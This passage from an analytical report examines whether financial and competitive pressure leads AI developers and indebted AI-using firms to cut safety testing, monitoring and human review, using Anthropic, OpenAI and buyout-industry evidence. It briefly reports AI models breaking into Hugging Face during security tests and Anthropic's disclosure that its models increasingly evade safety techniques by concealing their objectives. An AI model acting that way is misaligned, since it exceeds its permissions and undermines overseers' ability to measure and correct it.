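A lack of money doesn't explain these gaps well, since both companies had raised huge sums. They may have been moving too fast to notice the gaps, as mines did when metal prices rose. Both companies improved their monitoring within months, but only after an incident they had to explain in public.

In September 2026, Anthropic also committed to hosting outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and can judge its safety practices independently. It had begun working with them by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This matters more than a promise to monitor carefully, because it gives someone outside the company a chance to notice if monitoring declines.

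### Testing and release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from several months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, and shorter tests aren't always worse, but automated tests mostly find problems that someone has thought to look for.

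Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying that the model wasn't advanced enough to need one. Google's advertising profits meant it could easily afford to wait, so competition seems a better explanation for its late report than financial strain.

A year later, developers were holding some models back. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to selected organizations. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that Mythos might also be too expensive to sell widely. Anthropic was covering the first $100 million of the selected organizations' costs, and early estimates were that it would later charge about five times the price of its previous model. When a product is both dangerous and expensive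 to run, it's hard to tell how much revenue a company gives up by holding it back.

The summer's incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop training its own models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan reports that the pause covered some of OpenAI's training and lasted two weeks. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

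| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training | Two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Incidents during security tests |
| Anthropic, disclosed October 26 | Pretraining of a new frontier model | More than a month | Protecting weights from theft |
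| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve | Preventing misuse |

(*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, and a *frontier* model is one of the most capable in existence.)

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but said the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to help develop ways for the whole industry to slow down together.

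Anthropic's commitments have become more conditional on its rivals' progress. It once promised to delay models that could cause a catastrophe. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the new version applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down how much it would pay for safety. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model without waiting for anyone else.

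### One delay or two?

In its prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. It didn't name the model or give a date. In an essay on November 30, Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It isn't certain that these are the same delay.

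The two descriptions are very similar, since both concern pretraining, both mention theft of the weights, and six weeks is more than a month. Anthropic could have decided in October to postpone a run planned for November and described that decision in the filing. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei gave improving alignment as a second reason for the delay, while accounts of the prospectus mention only security. The word "delayed" in an October filing may also refer to a delay that had already ended.

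One delay seems more likely than two, since Amodei had good reason to mention a second in an essay about Anthropic's restraint. If there were two, they totaled at least ten weeks. Neither is likely to be the summer pause, which followed specific incidents, whereas Amodei said that no incident or credible threat had prompted the delay announced in November.

### What the delay cost

Anthropic hasn't said how much money the delay will cost. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue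 growth.

Suppose the next model would add $10 billion a year to Anthropic's revenue. If it arrived six weeks late, the company would lose about $1.2 billion, or less than 2% of its current annual revenue. The loss would be much larger if customers left for a competitor's model in the meantime and didn't come back.

Anthropic may also recover some of the cost, because delaying a training run frees computing power for research or for serving customers. It had recently been renting extra capacity at high short-notice prices, so the delay may have saved it some money.

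Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on November 30, according to Nolan. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that they were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. At that price, the rise had added almost $100 billion to the company's market value.

The six-week delay probably didn't make Anthropic worth $100 billion more. The shares had been volatile since the listing, and over the weekend people in the industry had been sharing unconfirmed rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The gain also didn't last. Based on Reuters figures, the shares had closed at about $91.50 before the announcement, and by December 4 they were back near that price.

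Anthropic's prospectus is a second, weaker piece of evidence. It disclosed a delay of more than a month, and investors still bid the shares well above the offer price when trading opened. If that was the delay announced on November 30, much of the announcement wasn't news.

Investors therefore seem willing to tolerate a delay that a company announces and explains. But few precautions are as visible as a delay described in a prospectus and an essay by the chief executive. Investors' calm reaction is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would be tempted to trim precautions they can't see, such as the monitoring of a routine training run.

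### Why six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its research continues, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Researchers can presumably use the delay to improve their methods and test them on smaller models. The run that starts in January should then produce a better model than one started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

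Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The forecasters want AI companies to pause research altogether while governments negotiate an international slowdown, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that view.

The forecasters expect a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. AI systems now do part of this research, so each wait slows the development of the next model. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these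 estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

The estimate of two to three days also doesn't measure whether the delay achieves its stated purpose, which is to give Anthropic time to secure its weights and improve alignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, the next model could be safer even if it arrives almost as soon. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, so one sign of how serious it is will be whether it ends the delay on schedule with the work unfinished.

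Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice.

### Do better-financed developers get better grades?

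The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 covers eight companies.

| Developer | Grade | Main source of money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | C+ | Outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | C | Google's profits |
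| xAI | D | Outside investors and lenders |
| Meta | D | Its own advertising profits |
| Z.ai | D | Outside investors |
| DeepSeek | D | A Chinese hedge fund |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Its parent company's profits |

The two highest grades went to companies that depended on outside investors, even though Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba could pay for AI out of profits from other businesses. This suggests that financial pressure was not the main influence on safety. xAI's D is easier to explain by financial pressure, since the company had borrowed $5 billion in 2025, but Meta got the same grade with far more money.

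Two of the five American companies had large profits of their own to draw on. Even if those two had ranked first and second, it could easily have been luck, since chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. The companies also differ in their founders' beliefs, legal form, age and the laws they operate under. With so many differences and so few companies, almost any ranking will match at least one of them.

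Safety practices may also affect a company's finances. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and investors may have done the same. If so, a reputation for safety would bring in money and staff, and anyone comparing finances with safety grades would mistake the result for the cause.

The grades are also a rough measure of conduct because they depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A developer that documents its work well may score better than one that does the same work but publishes less about it. The best grade was only a C+. Days before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that the company was not a safe AI developer.

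Following one company through a change in its financing would avoid some of these problems, since its founders and legal form stay the same. Anthropic announced a large transfer of staff to safety work less than two weeks after a record stock market listing, but the new money may not be what made it more cautious. It had begun moving engineers to security in April, long before the money arrived. The summer's break-ins, the employees' petition and a safety agreement with the White House also came before the announcement, and any of them could have prompted the transfer.

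## What does the evidence predict for AI developers?

Evidence from other industries suggests that an AI developer that ran short of money would protect the safety work its customers notice and cut internal monitoring and long-term research first. This is an inference, because no study has followed an AI developer through a financial crisis.

### Everyday failures and catastrophes

In other industries, buyouts seemed most dangerous where safety was hard to see, harm came late and fell on outsiders, and customers couldn't leave. AI models can cause harm under those conditions, but they can also cause harm that is quickly noticed and falls on customers who can leave.

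| | Everyday failure | Catastrophic harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A coding agent deletes a customer's files | A model helps an attacker shut down a power grid |
| Who can see the hazard? | Customers, once they use the model | Perhaps nobody, including the developer |
| How soon does harm appear? | Hours to months | Possibly years after a safety cut |
| Who bears it? | The customer, and the developer through lost sales | Mostly people who never bought anything |
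| Can the victims leave? | Usually | No |

Business customers do move their spending. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, down from almost 150% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers who disliked some of its models, problems with how it retained their data, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Anthropic had paused training that summer after security incidents, but Mowshowitz doesn't list the incidents among the causes.

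Some failures don't fit neatly into either column. For example, a security flaw in code that a model wrote may go unnoticed for a year, and by then the customer may not know which tool wrote the code.

Catastrophic risks are much harder to observe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result." A nursing home manager can at least count the nurses on duty. If an AI developer can't tell how safe its own model is, customers and investors can hardly reward it for making the model safer.

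Anthropic also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $10 billion on average. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.23 trillion on December 4, so the precaution saves shareholders at most $1.23 billion, and only if the accident would ruin the company. (This ignores the possibility that shareholders would be among the victims.)

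A high share price therefore gives owners more reason to be careful. If the price fell by 90%, the same precaution would save them only $123 million. For smaller disasters the gap may disappear, since Anthropic could pay for $100 billion of harm in cash if a court held it responsible.

### Who pays when customers want safety?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models everyday failures. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses customers or pays a fine.

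1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates its own fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travelers.

The chatbot's mistakes are part of an agency's cost for each unit it sells, which is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less relevant to travel. A larger b means mistakes cost more, a larger β means they decline faster with training, and a is the cost that would remain if training were perfect.

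Each agency has a target for total safety training:

k_m = (βbA / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

The agency's training target depends on the price of data, λ, and on A, the profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one. The agency adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 100 and the provider contributes 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider cuts its contribution to 40, the agency adds 60, and travelers notice no difference.

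Customers can therefore make up for a developer's cuts if they know about them. In Tsoy's model, the agencies see how much the provider has invested before they decide how much to add. Real customers often can't see what a developer spends on safety, and this hidden spending is what the theories of debt and short horizons predict owners will cut.

The provider in this model loses nothing when the chatbot makes a mistake. It invests in safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer chatbot, and bargaining gives it only part of that gain. If there are five agencies whose products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the provider has equal bargaining power, Tsoy's formulas imply that it keeps half of the gain when it charges a fixed subscription, but only about a third when it charges by use, as Anthropic mostly does. The agencies might all be better off if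 they jointly paid the provider to do more, since its training helps them all, but each negotiates alone.

Competition among the agencies, by contrast, increases spending on safety. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take travelers from its rivals. Because part of this gain comes at the rivals' expense, each agency spends more on safety than the agencies would choose if they planned together. With the same five agencies and β equal to 1, each aims for about twice the level of safety that would maximize the industry's total profit.

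But competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety. The same five agencies aim for about a quarter less safety than they would if their products didn't compete. So competition can lower total safety spending, even though it raises spending above what a coordinated industry would choose.

The model doesn't include debt. Companies never run out of cash, their owners don't plan to sell, and they can pay for any precaution that raises profit. Harm to outsiders affects a company's decisions only if it leads to a fine or damages the company's reputation. In an appendix, Tsoy includes harm to consumers when calculating what would be best for society, but this doesn't change what the companies do. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that decline steadily with more training data.

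In another appendix, moving liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to match. That result assumes the provider can pay every claim, which a judgment-proof provider cannot.

### When the victim is not the customer

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) argue in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the market gives companies too little reason to prevent many kinds of harm, especially harm that is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. Many of AI's potential victims are also third parties. Their example is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The customer wants the harmful output, so a safer version is worth less to them. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, the customer suffers from an unsafe chatbot and will pay for a better one.

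The two arguments mostly concern different victims, so both can be right. Tsoy's model also partly supports the report, because in the model the provider may invest too little even though its own customers bear all the harm.

Businesses will probably pay for safety when they would suffer from a failure themselves. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its records private, but it gains almost nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger design a virus. Some safety work, such as catching agents that exceed their permissions, protects both the bank and outsiders, so a developer has good commercial reasons to keep paying for it.

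It is also unclear whether courts would make developers pay for harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice and that several companies may share responsibility. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus covers harm to the public only as a possible cost to the company. This is expected in a document written for investors, but it means they learn little about harm the company would never have to pay for.

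Lenders have no strong reason to press for safety precautions. A 1996 American law reduced lenders' liability for cleaning up pollution on property that secured their loans. Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* found that borrowers whose lenders faced less of this liability polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, with little change in production or employment. Broadcom's guarantee already protects most of the money lent for Anthropic's chips. If the lenders also bear no liability for what the models do, the pollution study suggests that they will not demand precautions that protect outsiders.

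### Does a stock listing add pressure?

Going public probably adds some short-term pressure, though the evidence is mixed. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at companies that narrowly meet analysts' forecasts and linked the difference to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. These companies' injury rate was roughly 12% higher than others', according to a university release by Magelssen (2017). Missing a forecast even slightly can lower a company's share price; eBay's fell 22% when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

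By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance was weak and few workers belonged to unions. Managers also talked about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts took part. This seems to conflict with Cohn and colleagues' buyout study, in which injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that many analysts had covered. Perhaps analysts both discourage visible neglect of safety and create pressure to meet forecasts.

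Analysts may be less useful for monitoring safety at AI developers. Injury rates are fairly easy to compare across companies, but there is no standard count of how often a developer's monitoring missed something, whereas revenue appears in every quarterly report. If a stock market listing makes Anthropic less cautious, the most likely sign is that the company brings a release forward to improve a quarter's sales.

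The founders' voting control should reduce this pressure. In June 2026, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that a listing would push Anthropic either to put shareholders first or to create a class of shares with extra votes. Anthropic did the second through the founders' special share, which carries no claim on profits, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit duties, but a lower price wouldn't let shareholders remove the founders.

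Voting control protects safety only as far as the people who hold it care about safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Meta got a D in the *AI Safety Index*. Even with voting control, Anthropic's founders would have to offer terms that investors accepted if the company needed new money, and employees who receive part of their pay in shares might leave if the share price collapsed.

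### What if revenue or funding fell?

A shortage of money is probably a bigger danger than the listing, because scarce cash is the best-supported cause of safety problems in other industries. Anthropic has enough cash that it is unlikely to run short soon. The danger is greater at developers with less cash, or with heavier commitments relative to revenue, as OpenAI had in late 2025.

But a company can feel financial pressure long before its cash runs out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a start-up may lose its investors' support if it doesn't grow as promised, so its managers worry about survival even when its valuation is high. Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors to expect slower growth and warned that it might have to lower its prices. Anthropic has been moving business customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which should make a sudden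 fall in revenue less likely.

Anthropic's contracts also affect what it could cut. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If customers left, it would still owe for much of this capacity, so switching computers off would save little. Unless it could rent the capacity to someone else, it would have plenty of computing power but not much cash. Safety research that mainly needs computers might survive, while work that needs many people, such as reviewing alerts, would be an obvious thing to cut.

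In a boom, computing power is the more likely shortage. OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI systems complained of having too little of it while the company was growing fast. A developer could therefore neglect safety in both good times and bad, but different safety work would suffer in each.

### Does competition matter more?

While money is plentiful, competition probably influences release decisions more than financing does. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says this pressure may be unusually strong in AI because developers pay a lot to train a model but little to serve each additional customer, and the first to release one may gain a lasting advantage. Companies that take risks may then be the ones that survive. The same edition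 says that a risky release could also damage a company's reputation, and that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

Expert opinion also gives some support to competition as an explanation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant attributed severe harm to corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. Another expected companies to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". These are individual judgments rather than measurements of what companies do.

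Tsoy's result about competition doesn't contradict this, because it concerns businesses that compete by making fewer costly mistakes. Tsoy also considers a version with several competing AI providers, and finds that competition lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. But that version leaves out the main worry about AI developers, which is that they gain by releasing a model first.

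Competitive and financial pressures can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue, a small sum for a company with some $249 billion in cash. A developer with $2 billion left might not survive the same delay. Investors prefer to fund companies that seem to be ahead, so a developer that falls behind may also lose its funding.

Comparing Google with developers that depend on investors could help separate the effects of competition and financing, because Google can pay for AI from its advertising profits. If competition is the main reason developers become less cautious, Google should also become less cautious when a rival catches up. If financing mators as well, the developers that depend on investors should reduce their caution more than Google does.

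### Predictions and tests

The confidence levels in the table are rough judgments. "Moderate" means about a two-in-three chance of being right, and "low" means only slightly better than even. Nearly all the evidence comes from other industries, so every row relies on inference to apply it to AI.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Closest evidence | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
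| Safety spending: under financial strain, work that customers notice holds up and long-term research is the first to go | Customers punish visible failures quickly, while research pays off late and partly for others | Nursing homes added registered nurses, whom regulators watched, and cut other nursing staff | Moderate | After a large fall in revenue, a developer cuts reliability work as deeply as long-term research |
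| Safety spending: safety teams lack computing power in a boom and people in a slump | Computing is scarce during growth, but long contracts make it hard to save on later | OpenAI's safety team for the boom, nothing direct for the slump | Low | A developer in a slump keeps its safety staff but takes away their computing power |
| Monitoring: checks on a developer's internal use of AI weaken before checks on its products | Outsiders can't see internal checks, so cutting them costs few sales | Stein's model of hidden investment, and executives who said they would cut maintenance to meet a target | Moderate, but low where outside evaluators have good access | Evaluators find that internal monitoring is as thorough after budget cuts as before |
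| Deployment caution: tests get shorter just before a funding round or revenue deadline | A release brings in revenue now, while any harm comes later | Airlines had more accidents near profit targets, and companies that narrowly met forecasts had more injuries | Low | Testing times show no pattern around these dates |
| Deployment caution: a sharp fall in revenue or funding does more damage than a stock listing | A company that may not survive gives less weight to later harm | Injuries after the credit freeze, and worse care at hospitals whose banks cut back | Moderate | Caution drops at newly listed developers with ample cash, but not at developers in distress |

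The first prediction warrants only moderate confidence, partly because founders who care about long-term research might protect it at the expense of sales, whereas nursing home chains have few such owners. The prediction about deadlines is even weaker because the studies behind it are mostly correlational and concern profit targets, while AI developers are more likely to pursue revenue.

Outsiders can't yet run most of these tests. They would need to know the size of each safety team, the share of internal activity that a developer monitors, and the time between the end of training and release. Even then, better tools could explain a smaller safety budget or shorter safety testing. It would be better to compare several developers over the same period. If testing times fell by a fifth across the industry but by half at a developer that had just lost its funding, the extra fall would be much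 harder to attribute to better tools.

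## What does it predict for indebted companies that use AI?

The buyout studies apply more directly to companies that use AI models in their products or services (deployers) than to companies that develop the models, because private equity firms already own many deployers. *Nearly 1 in 8 U.S. Private Hospitals Are Now Owned* (Pennic, 2026) reports that private equity firms own nearly 12% of private hospitals in the United States.

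The studies suggest that an indebted company will be tempted to keep the savings from automation and cut the staff who check the AI's work. This is an inference, since no published study appears to compare how AI affects safety under private equity and under other owners.

### Selling AI through buyout firms

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a venture with private equity firms. Anthropic's main partners are Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Their $1.5 billion venture, now called Ode, has a team of about 160 people, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). OpenAI's venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, started with more than $4 billion. OpenAI owns a majority of it, and the private equity firm TPG leads the other investors (OpenAI, 2026).

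The ventures give AI developers access to many customers at once. OpenAI says its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Midsized companies often need outside help to deploy AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026).

A company that needs help to set up an AI system will probably also struggle to test it or to notice when it gets worse. The ventures' engineers can do this work at first, and Ode is supposed to support customers over the long term, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). But OpenAI's venture is starting with about 150 engineers and specialists, or one for every 13 of those businesses, from a consulting firm it is buying. The businesses' own staff will probably have to do much of the checking.

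The financial terms create some pressure to move fast. OpenAI guaranteed its partners a return of 17.5% a year for five years and must cover any shortfall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*. If that return compounds, $4 billion has to grow to about $9 billion in that time. The private equity firms can lose little on the venture, and they also gain if AI raises profits at the companies they own. Finance chiefs at private equity-owned companies were already under mounting pressure from their owners, Fortune (2026) reports.

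Ode, Anthropic's private-equity-backed venture, wants customers to pay for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. This would reward careful work if a result means fewer mistakes, but if it means lower costs, Ode could earn more by replacing a customer's employees than by helping those employees.

Other investors buy service businesses to automate them. Thrive Holdings, in which OpenAI owns a stake, does this with accounting and IT services firms (WinBuzzer, 2026). The price such an investor pays may already include the expected savings. Suppose it pays 120 for a company that earns 10 a year, expecting AI to raise earnings to 12. If careful automation raises them only to 11, the company is worth 110 at ten times earnings, and the investor has lost 10. Cutting 1 a year from human review would bring earnings to 12 and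 seem to recover the whole loss.

### Announcements and results

The figures that owners and suppliers have published so far mostly measure speed. The private equity firm Astorg says teams at its software companies are about three times as productive as before, according to Didymus (2026), in *AI boosts software productivity by up to 10x*. Basalt Health's software, which helps hospitals move patients on to further care, cut referral processing by 86% at Lifepoint Health and ScionHealth, according to Pennic (2026), in *Basalt Health Raises $20M to Scale Post-Acute AI Transition Platform*. Astorg and Basalt both benefit from impressive numbers, and their figures don't show whether the software made by Astorg's companies has more flaws or whether Basalt's patients went to the right place.

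The best-documented case of an investor buying a health care provider to introduce AI is Summa Health, a hospital system in Akron, Ohio. The venture capital firm General Catalyst bought it for $515 million in October 2025 through its subsidiary HATCo. Summa is a testing ground for products from companies that General Catalyst invests in, according to STAT's *Executives reveal tech initiatives at Summa Health*.

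Financially, the deal was almost the opposite of a leveraged buyout. The purchase money and Summa's own cash were enough to clear $850 million of debt, according to Fierce Healthcare's *General Catalyst's HATCo closes $515M acquisition of Summa Health*. Under the terms in the Ohio Attorney General's *Conditional Approval of Proposed Transaction by Nonprofit Health Care Entity* (2025), HATCo agreed to invest at least $350 million within five years and another $200 million within seven, and it can't sell the hospitals for ten years without a community foundation's consent. The approval sets no minimum number of clinical staff and doesn't mention AI. HATCo's chief executive, Daryl Tol, says no shareholders are pressing for immediate returns, Becker's Hospital Review reported in May 2026.

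If debt and short horizons lead owners to cut safety, Summa should be at less risk than a typical buyout company. But it has little money to spare, with an operating loss of $8 million on revenue of about $2 billion in 2024. Its owner, General Catalyst, also has an unusual conflict of interest. It backs all eight of the technology companies that Summa named in August 2026 as its first partners, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Summa Health to partner with 8 HATCo tech companies on transformation*. A failure at Summa would make those companies' products harder to sell elsewhere, so General Catalyst has a good reason to prevent failures, and also a reason to keep quiet about any that happen.

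Some Summa patients now get AI phone calls that help them prepare for surgery and manage their care after they leave the hospital. The effect on patient safety depends partly on what the calls replaced. They add a check if no nurse had time to phone, but if they replace a nurse's call, the patient may lose someone who would have noticed that they were short of breath.

We can't tell from the announcements which of these is happening, and Becker's account of the August plan includes no results for patients. HATCo had to keep all of Summa's employees for at least a year, and that year ended in October 2026. Summa's staffing over the next year will therefore be better evidence than its staffing so far. News reports put its workforce at more than 8,500 at the time of the sale and about 8,000 ten months later, but they may have counted different parts of the business.

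### What it costs to check an AI system

A company that uses an AI system has to review its output, investigate its mistakes, and test it on the company's own patients or customers, both before use and after updates. It also needs enough trained people available to take over if the system goes down. Most of the cost of these safeguards is wages, so cutting them raises EBITDA at once, and a buyer of the company may not notice the cuts.

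Local testing matters because a system can perform much worse than its supplier suggests. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis warning system at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Summa has hosted this kind of test too. In 2025, before the takeover, researchers published a test of Duke Health's sepsis model in a new community setting, and the news aggregator Mediformatica lists the study under Summa Health.

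A company can also weaken human review without dismissing anyone, by giving each reviewer more to review. A nurse who reviews 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. If the number rises to 600, the nurse has 48 seconds for each, though the company can still truthfully say that a nurse reviews every alert.

### A care home chain, worked through

Suppose the company in the earlier buyout example is a chain of care homes. It earns $10 million a year, and a fund bought it for $100 million, using $60 million of debt. Its 100 night workers cost $50,000 each per year, or $5 million in total. For $500,000 a year, it installs sensors and software that alert staff when a resident falls or has trouble breathing. All these numbers are invented.

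The chain could keep all 100 workers. The system replaces some of their routine rounds, so the chain saves 0.8 on overtime and agency shifts. The workers on duty review the alerts and can take over if the system fails, so the only extra checks are testing and incident reporting, which cost 0.1.

The chain could instead cut 30 workers and save 1.5. Proper checks would then cost 0.6, because the chain would have to pay people to review alerts and be on call in case of a failure.

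| In $ millions a year, unless marked | Same staff, with checks | 30 fewer staff, with checks | 30 fewer staff, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the AI system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of checks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rise in earnings | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Rise in sale price, at ten times earnings | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Gain on the owner's money, with 60 of debt | 5% | 10% | 25% |
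| Gain on the owner's money, without debt | 2% | 4% | 10% |

If the chain pays for proper checks, replacing workers with AI earns it only 0.2 a year more than using AI to help them, compared with 0.8 more if it drops the checks.

Now suppose the checks reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point. For example, the system might fail unnoticed one night, and several residents might die. The disaster would cost the chain 80 in claims and lost business. An owner without debt who plans to stay would lose an expected 0.8 a year by dropping the checks, so paying 0.6 for them makes sense. The chain is worth 104 with the checks in place, so an owner with 60 of debt has a stake of only 44. Dropping the checks costs this owner an expected 0.44 a year and saves 0.6.

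A planned sale can tempt even an owner without debt to drop the checks. Suppose the owner sells after two years and the buyer doesn't notice that the checks are gone. The owner saves 1.2 before the sale and adds 6 to the price, against an expected loss of 1.6. If the buyer notices and pays nothing extra, the owner saves only 1.2 and is better off keeping the checks. An owner with 60 of debt would still drop them, because that owner's expected loss over two years is only 0.88.

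Debt also leaves the chain with less cash in a bad year. The chain pays 5.4 a year in interest. If a cut in government payment rates reduced its earnings from 10.4 to 5.4, it would have nothing left after interest, while a chain without debt would still have 5.4. The 0.6 the indebted chain spends on checks would be one of the easiest costs to cut quickly. The evidence from other industries is stronger for cuts made when cash is short than for cuts made before a planned sale.

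Nonprofits can run short of money too. Trinity Health, a nonprofit hospital system, decided to lay off 557 IT workers and outsource some of their roles, citing financial pressure and increasingly complex technology (Hughes, 2026, *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers*). Contractors will do some of the work, so the layoffs may not reduce the number of people watching Trinity's systems.

### When AI makes care safer

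Residents of the example chain might be safer with AI than before, even if the owner cuts some staff. At night, one worker may be responsible for 30 people in separate rooms, and a sensor can detect a fall that nobody hears. This benefit should be largest where an employer can't fill its night shifts at all.

There is good evidence that AI monitoring can save lives in hospitals. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a system that predicts which patients are about to get much worse, as the nonprofit Kaiser Permanente introduced it in stages at 21 California hospitals. Among patients whose condition was bad enough to trigger an alert, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running. But nurses at a remote center reviewed the alerts and contacted hospital staff when necessary. The study measured the combined effect of the software and these nurses, so it doesn't show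 how well the software would work if an owner cut the nurses.

Mercy (2026), a hospital system based in St. Louis, reports more than 50,000 findings from imaging AI, including blood clots and brain bleeds. It published the figure with Aidoc, its software supplier and one of Summa's eight. The figure is hard to interpret because doctors might have found many of these problems just as quickly without the software.

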